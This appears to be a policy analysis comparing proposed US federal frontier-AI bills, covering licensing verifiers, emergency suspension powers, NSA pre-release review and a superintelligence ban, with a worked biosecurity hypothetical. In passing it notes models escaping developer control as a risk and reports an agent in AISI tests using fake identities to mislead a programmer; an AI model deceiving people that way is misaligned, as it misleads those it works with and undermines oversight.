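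A verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had spotted the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. Victims of a disaster could sue a verifier only over a death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", the standard that the U.S. Supreme Court refused to impose on the food distributor in *E.M.D. Sales*.

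Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification and doesn't accept corporate donations, welcomed the bill. A serious objection is that verifiers may not have adequate tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's proposed federal framework, noting that the framework's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that don't exist yet. Under the FRONTIER Act, license applicants would propose their own methods, which allows for progress but also lets a weak test become official.

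### Stopping a model in an emergency

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. It would work in these stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
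2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
4. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

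The government therefore has the burden of proof and has to meet it again every 90 days, but the burden may be fairly light. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the Secretary would have to show that a material risk exists now, not that a disaster is about to happen. The bill also requires only "adequate evidence", a phrase that federal contracting rules use as the standard for suspending a contractor and define as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts read the phrase the same way here, the standard would be lower than "more likely than not".

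The Secretary or an official the Secretary chooses would also run the hearing, so the department would decide whether it had met its own burden. OpenAI has the same conflict of interest when it judges its own models. A company could challenge a final order in court, but the judge could overturn it only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or unlawful.

Under Anthropic's AEGIS draft, Commerce Department officials who concluded that a model posed an imminent risk could not suspend it themselves but would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to do so, Business Today reported. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that no other federal agency could suspend a model. As the party asking for the order, the department would normally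 have the burden of persuasion.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement, but there is also a principled argument for it. A judge would have to hear both sides and give reasons, whereas officials shut down the company's best models in June 2026 without publishing any standard. The drawback is that the model would stay in use while the judge decided, although courts can issue temporary orders within a day or two in urgent cases.

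Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since asked for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. Unlike an emergency power, such a limit could be enforced without proof that the AI was about to cause harm.

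The Senate draft would reverse the order of events in AEGIS. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. A judge might make the final decision under both plans, but under the Senate's, the model would presumably be off the market during the case. In mid-September the negotiators hadn't published a text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

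The SAFE AI Act would combine disclosure with a similar emergency power. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 and asked experts for comments. In the press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy said that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which seems to put the burden of proof on developers. But Jacobs described the power to stop a model as one for "a serious and immediate danger", which suggests that the government would have to show the danger first. The bill could fit both statements by requiring developers to submit evidence before release and the government to justify any ban, but then a developer could release a model after submitting weak evidence.

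### Review before release

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require the government to review a model before its public release. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review it, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

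This is stronger than President Trump's June order, which made a similar review voluntary, but it shares a weakness with the 1938 drug law, under which an application took effect if officials did not act by a deadline. A deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but it also gives them a reason to send a huge file late and answer questions slowly. The Commerce Department could prevent this by starting the clock only when the file is complete and stopping it while the agency waits for an answer.

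Gottheimer argues that private testing organizations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His argument is strong for weapons, since much of what the government knows about them is secret. It is weaker for loss of control, because the NSA would not necessarily test what models would do without permission. It would review them for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

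The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. After that, a company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

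The bill treats superintelligence separately and would prohibit it permanently, so a developer couldn't obtain permission by proving that its system was safe, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence set conditions for lifting its prohibition. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call says include the ability to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. Read literally, the deception criterion might cover existing models, since an agent in AISI's tests used fake identities to mislead a programmer. The department would have to define these characteristics carefully, because some reckless violations would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

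The sponsors of a bill to ban artificial superintelligence cite promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to halt or delay development if their safeguards couldn't keep up (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Casar, one of the sponsors, called AI "less regulated than the average food truck". Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course.

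Critics say an American pause would help foreign rivals, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek such an agreement, but the American pause wouldn't depend on getting one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

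### One uncertain model under three bills

Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to release it. Evaluators ask 80 novices to do a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of making a virus. Three of the 40 who use the model succeed, compared with one of the 40 who don't. This result is compatible with the model being no help and with it making success ten times as likely. The evaluators report that they can neither show that the model is dangerous nor rule out that it is.

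**Under the AEGIS draft, the company releases the model.** The evaluators haven't identified an imminent risk, so they don't have to send the Commerce Department an urgent report. If the department went to court anyway, it would have to persuade a judge that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. Its best argument would be that even a 5 percent chance of helping terrorists kill thousands of people is a danger in itself. A judge might accept that in principle, but the evaluators' testimony would be weak because they couldn't say whether the chance was 5 percent or zero. The company would still have to publish a report on the model, so the public might at least learn that the evaluators were unsure.

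**Under the American AI Security Act, the company probably releases the model within about two months.** The NSA wouldn't seem to need proof of danger before making a recommendation. While still unsure, it could ask the company to block questions about viruses or limit access to known laboratories, and the company would have to comply before release. If the NSA hadn't settled the question after 60 days, the company could release the model with no new safeguards. The agency would therefore do better to recommend precautions on day 50 than to look for a definite answer until day 61.

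**Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company can't release the model.** During the pause, even a model with perfect trial results would have to wait for the department and its rules. After the pause, the company would need approval, and an inconclusive trial wouldn't satisfy any rule that required the company to show the model was safe. If the department decided that the model could help design biological weapons, the ban on precursor characteristics would apply, and better safeguards might not be enough.

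Government delay has opposite effects under the last two bills, because delay by the NSA would allow the model's release while delay by the Department of Artificial Intelligence would block it. The department's bill makes the pause last until the department is fully staffed, so a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by not filling its jobs. A time limit would prevent this, but a government unwilling to make rules could then wait for the pause to expire and leave none in place.

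If the evaluators' best guess was a 1 in 20 chance that the model was dangerous, the invented figures in the earlier comparison of testing, delay and a ban would justify a six-month delay but not a ban. AEGIS would not let the government delay the model's release without stronger evidence. The American AI Security Act would allow a delay of up to two months, plus any safeguards the NSA requested by the deadline. The Sanders–Casar pause might last years and would apply to every covered model, including those that evaluators had no particular reason to suspect. On those figures, the American AI Security Act comes closest to the right response, provided that missing the deadline doesn't also remove the safeguards.

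### State laws and the new Congress

Some of the federal bills would also weaken duties that states have already imposed. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. AEGIS would override similar state rules, although Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law.

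The FRONTIER Act came from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Supporters of a single federal rule reply that different state rules are expensive to follow. That is a fair objection to 50 different reporting forms, but not a reason for the federal rule to require less evidence than the states do.

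The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January, because unpassed bills lapse when Congress's term ends. Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are less strict, and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte. The Senate negotiations may change even more, because Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz, two of the three senators leading them, will lose control of the Senate's agenda and its Commerce Committee, respectively.

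Some developers now have a commercial reason to want a law. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that shared standards are needed so that more cautious companies aren't left at a disadvantage, Phillips reports. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on December 2 and again demanded a pause. But Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 votes most bills need to advance there, and they are well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto by President Trump.
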